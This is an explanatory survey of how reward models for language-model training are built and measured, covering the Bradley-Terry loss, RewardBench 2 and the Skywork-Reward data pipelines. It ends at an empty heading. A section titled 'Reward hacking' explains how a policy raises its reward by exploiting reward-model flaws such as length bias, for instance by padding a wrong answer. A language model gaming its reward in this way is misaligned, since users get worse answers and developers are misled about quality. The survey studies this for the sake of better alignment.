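# Methods for Building More Accurate Reward Models for Language Model Training

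## What a reward model is and what it means for one to be accurate

A reward model is a model trained to score or rank responses to a prompt, as a substitute for human judgment. Developers use reward models late in the training of a large language model, when it already writes fluent text but must still learn which answers people want. The language model whose responses the reward model scores is called the policy.

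Some tasks need no learned judge because a program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Most requests can't be checked this way. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside such domains, the criteria for a good answer are more varied and there is often no reference answer. For example, suppose a user asks whether a dog can have chocolate. Response A is short. It says no, because chocolate contains theobromine, which poisons dogs, and tells the owner to call a vet if the dog has already eaten some. Response B thanks the user for a great question, spends several warm sentences on how much dogs enjoy treats, and concludes that a small piece now and then is harmless. Anyone who knows about dogs prefers A, but a program that looks for a matching string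 can't identify A as better without a reference answer.

A human rater can judge one pair of responses, but no team of raters could read every response that a policy writes during training, which often runs for thousands or millions of batches, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgments and then scores responses that no person has read.

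### From preference pairs to a trained policy

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the better response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a pipeline that much of the later work has kept. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for fine-tuning GPT-3 and then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so one ranking of nine gives 36. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on pairs from 33,000 prompts, then used it to train the policy on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

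Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small linear layer that maps the model's internal state at the end of the response to a single number.

That number has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The InstructGPT team also subtracted a penalty from the score for drift from the starting policy, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The other use is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Developers can also combine the two by fine-tuning the policy on the high-scoring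 samples, a method that *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists as rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

A label gives the better of two responses but no measure of how good either one is. To get scores out of such labels, most developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

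$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ frees the score $r_i$ to take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the reward model $r_\theta$ should make the observed label as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of its probability, averaged over all pairs, and the result is the Bradley-Terry loss:

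$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A about dogs and chocolate a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.0. The predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is then $\sigma(2.0 - 1.0) \approx 0.73$. If the labeler preferred A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the labeler preferred B, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the observed label, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, and little for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

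The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 1.0. Because both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, the constant added to their scores is arbitrary and can differ from one prompt to the next. A 2.0 for advice on dogs and a 1.5 for a poem do not mean that the advice is better than the poem. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. Even so, a Bradley-Terry score has no built-in level above which a response counts as good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to fix this by having the model predict a distribution over fixed quality ratings.

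The formula also rests on assumptions about people, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) list in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: every response has one fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses being compared follows a logistic distribution. They also note that each response typically appears in only one comparison. That is far too little data to estimate its score in isolation, so the reward model has to infer scores from features that responses share. This lets it score new text, but it can also learn to rely on the wrong features.

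### Forms of output and scoring patterns

A reward model need not output a bare number. Liu and colleagues sort the designs by what the model produces. A scalar reward model outputs one number for a response and no text. A semi-scalar one first writes a critique, meaning an evaluation in words, and then a separate output layer produces the number. A generative reward model produces text alone, and a program reads the score or verdict out of that text. The other distinction concerns what gets scored: pointwise judging gives each response its own score, while pairwise judging picks the better of two. Here are the two answers about the dog, as each kind of model might judge them:

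| Output | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| A number | A: 2.0<br>B: 1.0 | 1.0 in favor of A |
| A critique, then a number | A: "Correct, and tells the owner what to do." 2.0<br>B: "Friendly, but the advice is dangerous." 1.0 | "A warns of a danger that B denies." 1.0 in favor of A |
| Text alone | A: "Correct and useful. Score: 8 out of 10."<br>B: "Pleasant to read, wrong on the main point. Score: 2 out of 10." | "B is warmer, but its central claim is false. The better response is A." |

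A scalar reward model normally returns the same score for the same input, so running it again doesn't help. A reward model that writes text can produce a different critique on each run, and developers can combine several runs by taking the majority verdict or adding up the scores. Using more compute at inference, when the reward model is in use, can therefore improve the judgment.

Pairwise judging fits best-of-N poorly. It cannot score a single response, and finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons in a knockout, or 120 if every response is compared with every other. Pointwise scoring avoids these problems, but on a ten-point scale two decent responses often both get an 8. There is some evidence for pairwise judging when the LLM judge is a general language model that has been prompted to evaluate responses but not trained to do so. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues,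 2024) cites work in which such a judge agreed more closely with humans when it compared pairs than when it assigned scores.

Written critiques also raise the question of what training should reward. The probability that a generative reward model produces a critique $c$ and then a verdict $l$ splits into two factors:

$$P(c, l \mid x, y_A, y_B) = P(c \mid x, y_A, y_B)\; P(l \mid x, y_A, y_B, c).$$

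*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses this distinction to separate two kinds of supervision. With an outcome reward, the reward depends only on whether the final verdict matches the label, in the hope that better critiques will follow. A critique that praises response A for its friendly tone and then picks A gets the same reward as one that mentions the poison. The other kind also supervises the critique.

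### Label accuracy, calibration and usefulness in training

When researchers call a reward model accurate, they nearly always mean label accuracy: the share of test items on which the model's choice agrees with the reference label. For $n$ test pairs and a model that outputs scores,

$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r_\theta(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r_\theta(x_i, y_{r,i})\big],$$

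where the bracket counts 1 if the chosen response has the higher score and 0 otherwise. Guessing gets half of the pairs right. This is the kind of figure that public benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 report.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on who supplied the labels. On human comparisons of summaries, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports 64.8% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the earlier work that collected the comparisons reported between 57.4% and 67.5% for its own model of that size. Disagreement among people limits how high these numbers can go. In the earlier work, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. If two people who judge independently agree on 73% of pairs, then even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match one person's label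 on at most about 84% of them, because no reward model can predict the remaining disagreement among people.

Label accuracy ignores the size of the score difference, but calibration depends on it. A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among all the pairs to which it assigns 0.73, labelers should prefer the favored response about 73% of the time. Multiplying every score by ten changes the scores in the dog example to 20 and 10, which raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.99995. The order of the responses and the label accuracy stay the same, but the model is now far too confident.

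Poor calibration does no harm in best-of-N sampling if it preserves the order of the scores, because the highest score stays the highest. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model that has to pick out good responses only needs to preserve their order, so the Bradley-Terry loss is one option among several. Calibration matters more when someone wants to read the score as a degree of confidence or average it with other scores.

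A third property, usefulness in training, is the one developers ultimately want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers train a reward model to compare pairs correctly but then use its scores to train a policy, and that this mismatch can lead to a worse policy. For example, two reward models might both get 90% of test pairs right. The first makes its mistakes on near-ties, where the choice hardly matters. The second consistently overrates confident falsehoods, which are rare in the test set, and a policy trained against it will start to produce them. Developers therefore have to train policies to find out how much a gain in label accuracy improves them.

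### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward model, without giving better responses. This requires no intent, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores well. Suppose the reward model from the dog example adds half a point for every extra hundred words. Padding response B with 300 more words of pleasantries then raises its score from 1.0 to 2.5, above the correct answer's 2.0. A policy trained on such scores learns to pad its responses, so its average reward rises even though its advice is still wrong.

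The fault in this example is length bias, a tendency to score longer responses higher regardless of their quality. A reward model can acquire it if the responses that labelers preferred also tended to be longer. The judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, includes an instruction not to let length influence the evaluation. Correcting for length during training does not always help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on length. A length correction in the training objective did not stop performance from falling under heavy optimization, and may have made the decline worse.

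*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of that decline. It used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As optimization against a proxy increased, through either reinforcement learning or best-of-N, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy, so it peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$.

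The height of that peak depends on the amount of preference data, but it rises slowly as data are added. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a gain that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. Across that 500-fold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The labels came from a model, and the experiments selected or reweighted fixed samples without training a policy, so the law may not fully apply to human labels and reinforcement learning. If it does, even a large increase in comparisons of the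 same kind would improve a reward model only modestly.

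## RewardBench 2 and the measurement of accuracy

To test whether a change has made a reward model more accurate, developers need labeled comparisons that the model has never trained on. A preference benchmark supplies them. For each prompt, it contains two or more responses and a label marking the best one, and a reward model's score is how often it picks that response. The benchmark's builders decide where the prompts come from, who or what writes the responses, and who judges them. These decisions affect scores so much that the same reward model can get 94% on one benchmark and 57% on another.

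Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, in 2024. It contains 2,985 prompts with two responses each, divided into Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*). Lambert's team took many of the pairs from existing chat benchmarks and checked the labels by hand. They added coding problems with one correct and one buggy solution, prompts that a model should or should not refuse, and adversarial pairs meant to mislead a careless judge. Within a year or so, the best reward models judged more than 90% of the pairs correctly, which made it hard to tell them apart.

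### How RewardBench 2 gets its prompts and labels

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the one behind the original RewardBench, built its successor, *RewardBench 2*, to provide harder comparisons and new prompts. Most earlier benchmarks borrowed prompts from tests that developers later run on the trained policy. A reward model that does well on such a benchmark may seem to produce good policies simply because the same questions appear in both places. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished questions that people typed to chatbots and agreed to share. The team started with around 3,000 prompts, cut them to 1,865, and checked that none overlapped with twenty common evaluations. Most of the responses come from a pool of 20 language models.

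The labels come from a different procedure in each of the six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What the correct response does | How the team labeled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids false or invented facts | Two LLM judges had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tested the constraint, then a manual check |
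| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote over sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | By construction: wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several valid answers | Manual check |

The labels in math and precise instruction following are probably the most reliable, since a person looked at every item and the questions have definite answers. The factuality labels are less reliable. The team spot-checked them, but they mostly record what two language models agreed on, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as those models gets credit for them. In Focus, the team verified the method of generating wrong responses but did not check each response.

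### From the better of two to the best of four

In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the correct response above all three. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two responses.

The change lowers scores even if the reward model is exactly as good as before. Take a model that is right on 90% of pairs. To pick the best of four, it must get three comparisons right, and if its errors were independent, the probability would be

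$$0.9^3 = 0.729,$$

or about 73%. For a model that is right on 80% of pairs, the figure is 51%.

Independence is only an approximation, because all three comparisons involve the same correct response. If the model underrates that response, it will tend to lose to several wrong ones at once. A coin-flipping judge shows the problem: the formula gives it $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$, but its real success rate is 25%. The Bradley-Terry strengths from the previous section handle this better. A response that wins 90% of its pairs has nine times the strength of each rival, and if its chance of coming first is its share of the total strength, that chance is $9/(9+1+1+1) = 75\%$. For a pairwise accuracy of $a$, the same reasoning gives

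$$\frac{a}{3 - 2a},$$

which correctly returns 25% when $a$ is one half. At 90% pairwise accuracy, the true four-way figure could lie anywhere from 70%, if the model never fails more than one comparison on the same prompt, to 90%, if all its failures fall on the same prompts.

The Ties domain covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and has its own scoring rule. A reward model gets credit if it scores every valid answer above every invalid one, and further credit if the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0. The gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so it passes both tests. If "red" got 5.0 instead, the spread would be 2.4 and the model would fail the second test. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by switching from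 "green" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "green".

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. The small domains make the average noisy. For a model near the top of the table, sampling error alone is roughly two points in either direction, so a one-point lead is little evidence that one model is better than another.

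RewardBench 2 scores are comparable across papers only when the papers use the same scoring method. Malik and colleagues report four-way accuracy, while *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports pairwise accuracy, which is an easier test. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, gets 73.1 on four-way accuracy, and its version 0.2 gets 79.7 on pairwise accuracy. The easier scoring could account for all of the almost seven-point difference between the versions.

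### What the other benchmarks add

Four other benchmarks appeared in October 2024, and each covers something that RewardBench had mostly left out.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model still prefers a correct response when the presentation favors one with subtle errors. In the earlier example, the short warning that chocolate poisons dogs would compete with a longer, better formatted answer that gets the central fact wrong. Of nearly 40 reward models, even the best had trouble beating chance when style favored the wrong response.

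Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark built by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The human preference part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages. The correctness part instead uses questions with checkable answers in general knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following. Frick's team sampled 32 responses to each question from a single model, threw out most questions that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. Because both responses in a pair come from the same model, a reward model can't pick the correct one by recognizing a stronger model's writing style. The mistakes are also ones that a policy would actually make, whereas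 RewardBench and RM-Bench rely partly on deliberately inserted errors.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 49 real-world scenarios and includes both pairwise and best-of-N tests. Malik and colleagues classify it, like the preference part of PPE, as measuring agreement with human or LLM judges rather than correctness.

*JudgeBench* (2024) is a small, hard benchmark of 350 response pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, with labels based on objective correctness. LLM judges evaluate each pair twice, with the order swapped, because many of them favor whichever response comes first. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it needs no such correction. In the original tests, GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, and reward models scored between 59% and 64%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*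 (2025). With 350 pairs, the sampling margin is about five points either way, so these scores barely distinguish the reward models.

### A high score need not carry over

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model built on a 27-billion-parameter language model from Google, shows how far these benchmarks can disagree. Liu and colleagues list its results next to those of GPT-4o, used as a judge:

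| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.1 | 86.7 |
| PPE, human preference | 56.6 | 67.1 |
| PPE, correctness | 56.6 | 57.6 |
| RMB | 60.2 | 73.8 |

The reward model leads by more than seven points on RewardBench but trails by more than ten on PPE's human preferences and on RMB. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have picked the reward model, even though it does worse everywhere else in the table.

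Part of the explanation may be that developers had tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions tracked each other less closely for other groups' reward models than for their own, and they suggest that the first version had become a target. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same Skywork model scores 75.8 on RewardBench 2, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model still performs well on new prompts of a similar kind, but it predicts the votes of Chatbot Arena users poorly.

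Some of the accuracy measured on those human votes is just agreement that longer is better. Frick and colleagues included a dummy judge that always prefers the longer response, and it matched 59.8% of the votes, three points better than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. On PPE's correctness questions, the same rule scored 46%, worse than guessing. On the pairs where voters chose the shorter response, several LLM judges that otherwise did reasonably well fell below 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52% on these pairs with one standard judging prompt and 45% with another, so a judge's accuracy also depends partly on its prompt.

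Frick's team also used each judge's choices in PPE to rank the 20 language models that had written the responses, and compared that ranking with the one from human votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came last of all the judges in pairwise accuracy but had a rank correlation of 0.95, close to the 0.97 of the best judges. The length rule's correlation was only 0.34. Errors on individual pairs probably cancel out over the many comparisons in which each model takes part, so a judge that is barely better than chance on a single pair can still identify the better language model overall. This is good enough for a leaderboard, but reinforcement learning uses the reward on each individual response, and pairwise accuracy was the more informative measure in Frick's training experiment.

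### Label noise and human disagreement

Wrong labels lower everyone's score, and they also shrink the differences between reward models. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels on a set of pairs is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the reward model's own errors. A model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 78%. The ten-point difference between the last two shrinks to eight points when measured, and a lab with a small test set may miss it.

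Label errors can reverse the ranking of reward models if they depend on something a model can learn. For example, if annotators favor longer responses, a length-biased model will look better than an unbiased one, as the dummy judge on PPE shows.

On questions of taste, "wrong" may not be the right word, because people want different things. For the InstructGPT contractors, the ceiling on predicting one person's choice was about 84%. In Frick's original tests, the best judge of Arena votes was an ensemble of language models at 68.6%. If Arena users agree with one another about as often as those contractors did, judges could still improve a lot. But the ceiling for Arena is probably lower than 84%, because each user judges answers to their own question, often with a private idea of a good answer that no judge can infer from the text.

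Builders can raise the ceiling by dropping the pairs that people disagree about. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for legal questions. Legal annotators wrote scoring rubrics, a program or a language model graded responses against them, and the team kept a pair only if a human check confirmed the automatic preference. In a blind re-check of 67 of the 1,331 pairs (5%), two people agreed about 84% of the time, excluding ties. By the same calculation as for the InstructGPT contractors, that implies a ceiling of roughly 91%. But with so few pairs re-checked, the agreement rate could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The filtering may also have removed the hardest legal questions, since it kept only pairs that an automatic grader could already rank correctly.

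### Frontier models as judges

A developer can also use a strong general model as an LLM judge instead of a specialized reward model. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks, with two general models as reference points. Mix-GRM is their own generative reward model, and FARE-8B is another generative reward model. All RewardBench 2 figures here are pairwise.

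| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 95.3 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 86.4 |
| Mix-GRM (8B) | 91.8 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-v0.2 (8B) | 93.9 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 61.7 | 76.5 |
| FARE-8B | 86.3 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 83.2 | 62.5 | 75.9 |

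The general models lead by seven points or more on average, but their lead depends heavily on the benchmark. On RewardBench, the older Skywork model is within two points of them. On RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and misleading style, it is about 20 points behind, so RM-Bench now separates general models from small reward models much better than RewardBench does. The RM-Bench scores are averages over the whole benchmark and may hide weaker results on pairs where style favors the wrong answer. On RMB, the general models have almost no advantage, and FARE-8B beats Gemini-3-Flash.

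The comparison isn't quite fair to specialized training, because the open reward models in Zhang's table have between 7 and 16 billion parameters and the general models are far larger. It also leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, the strongest family of open scalar reward models in Malik and colleagues' results. In their four-way table, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 comes first with 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scores 76.5, even though the team tried two judging prompts for each general model and kept the better result.

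The two models have different strengths that their averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 89.8 in math, 12 points above the Skywork model, which fits the idea that a judge that can solve a problem can more easily spot a wrong solution. In Focus, Skywork scores 98.4 and Gemini 80.5. The wrong responses there fluently answer a slightly different question, which seems to fool a general model more often than one with reward training. Both models score lower on precise instruction following, at 66.3 and 61.9.

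Much of a reward model's ability seems to come from the language model it is built on. Malik's team trained reward models on several base models. In the math domain, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is known to be good at math, beat 70-billion-parameter reward models built on Llama. Changing the preference data had no clear effect on math, but one dataset helped with safety and focus, another helped with factuality, and combining the two gave the best average score.

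### Legal questions

These results do not all transfer to legal questions. There, Huang and colleagues measured 81.1% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama, which had previously led Gemini by almost five points. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 86.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The best specialized reward models reached about 78%.

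Huang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good legal preference data, and conclude that general preferences transfer poorly to law. Their table suggests that the base model also matters. The dataset is in Chinese, and the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on the Chinese model Qwen3-8B scores 78.1%, seven points more than the version built on Llama. Without any reward training, Qwen3-8B scores 75.7% when prompted as a judge, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 67.4%. Specialized reward models therefore beat prompted general models of the same size by about three points, and the frontier models lead because they are much more capable to begin with.

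Legal training did not help much either. LegalOne-8B, a language model specialized in law, scored 74.7% as a judge, slightly less than the general Qwen3-8B. Giving the judge a reference answer helped more, raising Claude Opus 4.7 from 86.9% to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 86.1%. This is only a partial remedy, because most requests that need a reward model have no reference answer. But it shows that many of the errors came from not knowing the law rather than from an inability to compare two answers.

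### Personal preferences

A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent preferences that differ between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on such preferences with 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about art, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of things its user wanted covered. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that follows the list and one that deliberately avoids it. Human raters gave the rejected responses between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's wishes.

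No reward model did better than 75.9% in any of the three subject areas. Gemini-3-Flash had the best result, and the ranking below it has little to do with size or recency. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a scalar model from 2024, roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its 20-billion-parameter version did worse.

Ma and colleagues read this as a failure to handle personal preferences, but in the main test the reward models were given no information about the user, so they could not account for those preferences. They probably beat chance because the rejected responses were also slightly worse in general. Raters scored them about half a point lower for helpfulness. The 75.9% is therefore better understood as a measure of how well general quality predicts personal preference without information about the user.

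In follow-up experiments on personalization, adding the user's past questions to the input lowered accuracy, since ordinary reward models have never trained on that kind of material. The team then trained a separate model to turn those questions into a short list of what the user probably wants, and gave the reward model that list instead. Accuracy recovered and often rose above its level with no information about the user. With the user's true list, accuracy was nearly perfect, so the hard part is working out what a person wants from their past questions.

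## Skywork-Reward and better data for scalar reward models

The Skywork models in the previous section's tables are plain scalar reward models. Skywork AI, a lab of the Chinese company Kunlun, trained them with the standard Bradley-Terry loss and put most of its effort into the preference pairs. Their results are therefore a good indication of how much a reward model can improve through better data alone.

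### The first Skywork-Reward

In 2024, developers often trained reward models on several hundred thousand pairs or more. For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started with 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and kept only about 80,000.

About 93% of the starting pool came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses. An older reward model, ArmoRM, had scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest and lowest scorers became the chosen and rejected responses. The Skywork team ranked the pairs by the average of their two scores and kept the top 30% in math, the top 30% in coding and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM tended to score answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from 70-billion-parameter versions. The team took this for a bias and subtracted 0.05 or 0.1 from the scores of the weaker models'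 answers. They set these offsets by hand, without searching for the best values.

The safety pairs came from WildGuardMix, where a refusal is the better response to a harmful prompt and the worse response to a harmless one. Training on all the adversarial pairs hurt general accuracy more than it helped safety. The team then kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the model already ranked correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss of general accuracy. Such pairs produce small gradients under the Bradley-Terry loss, which may be why they reduced general accuracy so little.

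To test the selection, the team trained the same two base models on three datasets and compared their RewardBench scores:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier public mixture of 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| All 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| The selected 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using different sources. Filtering added only about a point, but it also cut the data by almost four fifths. The team tried seven alternative loss functions on the Gemma model, and none beat the standard loss. The alternatives scored between 87.6 and 93.7, against 93.8 for the standard loss.

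### Overlap with RewardBench

While the team was writing its paper, the maintainers of RewardBench reported that the team's training data was contaminated with test material. About 5,000 prompts in one Magpie subset overlapped with prompts in the benchmark, according to a script that looks for shared sequences of at least seven words. The maintainers suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which had generated the subset, had been trained on the same public prompts and reproduced them.

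The team released a cleaned version, v0.2, with 4,957 fewer pairs, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Other datasets had the same problem. The script flagged more than 15,000 prompts in the earlier mixture of 700,000 pairs.

Retraining on the cleaned data raised the Llama model's RewardBench score from 92.5 to 93.1 and the Gemma model's from 93.8 to 94.3. If the overlap had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. The team suspects that the removed pairs expressed preferences that differ from RewardBench's. But the gains are small enough to be noise, and on RewardBench 2 the retrained models did slightly worse, with Llama falling from 73.1 to 71.8 and Gemma from 75.8 to 75.3. The overlap probably had little effect on the scores, because it was in the prompts. Llama generated the responses in the training pairs, so the models were not simply learning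 the benchmark's answers.

Overfitting to the benchmark is harder to rule out. With further filtering, the team reached 96.8 on RewardBench but did not release those models, partly because it could not tell whether the reward signal had really improved. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also points out that in RewardBench's math pairs, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that favors boxed answers can get these pairs right without checking any math.

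### How Skywork-Reward-V2 divided the labeling

By mid-2025, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. Even INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the earlier open model with the highest average across seven benchmarks, was trained on a version of the 80,000 Skywork pairs in which GPT-4o had rated how much better each chosen response was. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) concluded that open preference data had stopped improving. They collected 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and built a two-stage pipeline to identify which labels to trust.

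In the first stage, language models annotated each pair with its task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user seemed to want, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then labeled a small part of the data. They could search the web, have a language model run code, or consult a frontier model, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Their labels formed a "gold" set for testing. Labels from language models formed a "silver" set for training. The team then repeated the following loop eight times:

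1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, retrieve similar unlabeled pairs, and retrieve more of them where the reward model did badly. If $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label, the number retrieved is 8 when $p \le 0.5$ and $\lceil 8(1-p) \rceil$ otherwise. A pair that the model got wrong brings in eight new ones, a pair with $p = 0.7$ brings in three, and a pair with $p = 0.95$ brings in one.
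3. Have a group of language models label the retrieved pairs. Each prompt includes up to eight similar pairs with their human labels as examples, and the pipeline combines repeated verdicts within each model and then across models.
4. Add the new human labels to the gold set and the new machine labels to the silver set.

This produced about a million pairs. The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions without human labeling. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's original label, the pipeline kept the pair unchanged. If not, the language models judged it again, with human-labeled examples in the prompt. The team also trained a separate "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs only. A further filter required the original label to agree with the gold model and with either the language models or the best first-stage model. About 5 million pairs passed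 this filter without new labeling.

The pipeline kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. The team also tried swapping the chosen and rejected responses in discarded pairs and training on the swapped pairs. In a random sample, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the swapped ones. When the two first-generation Skywork models did the filtering instead, people agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the swapped ones.

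The human-verified part of the data was small. The paper gives an upper limit of 500,000 pairs, but its rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over nine months implies only about 80,000 to 120,000. At the stated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, verifying them would have cost about $8,000 to $82,000.

### Benchmark results

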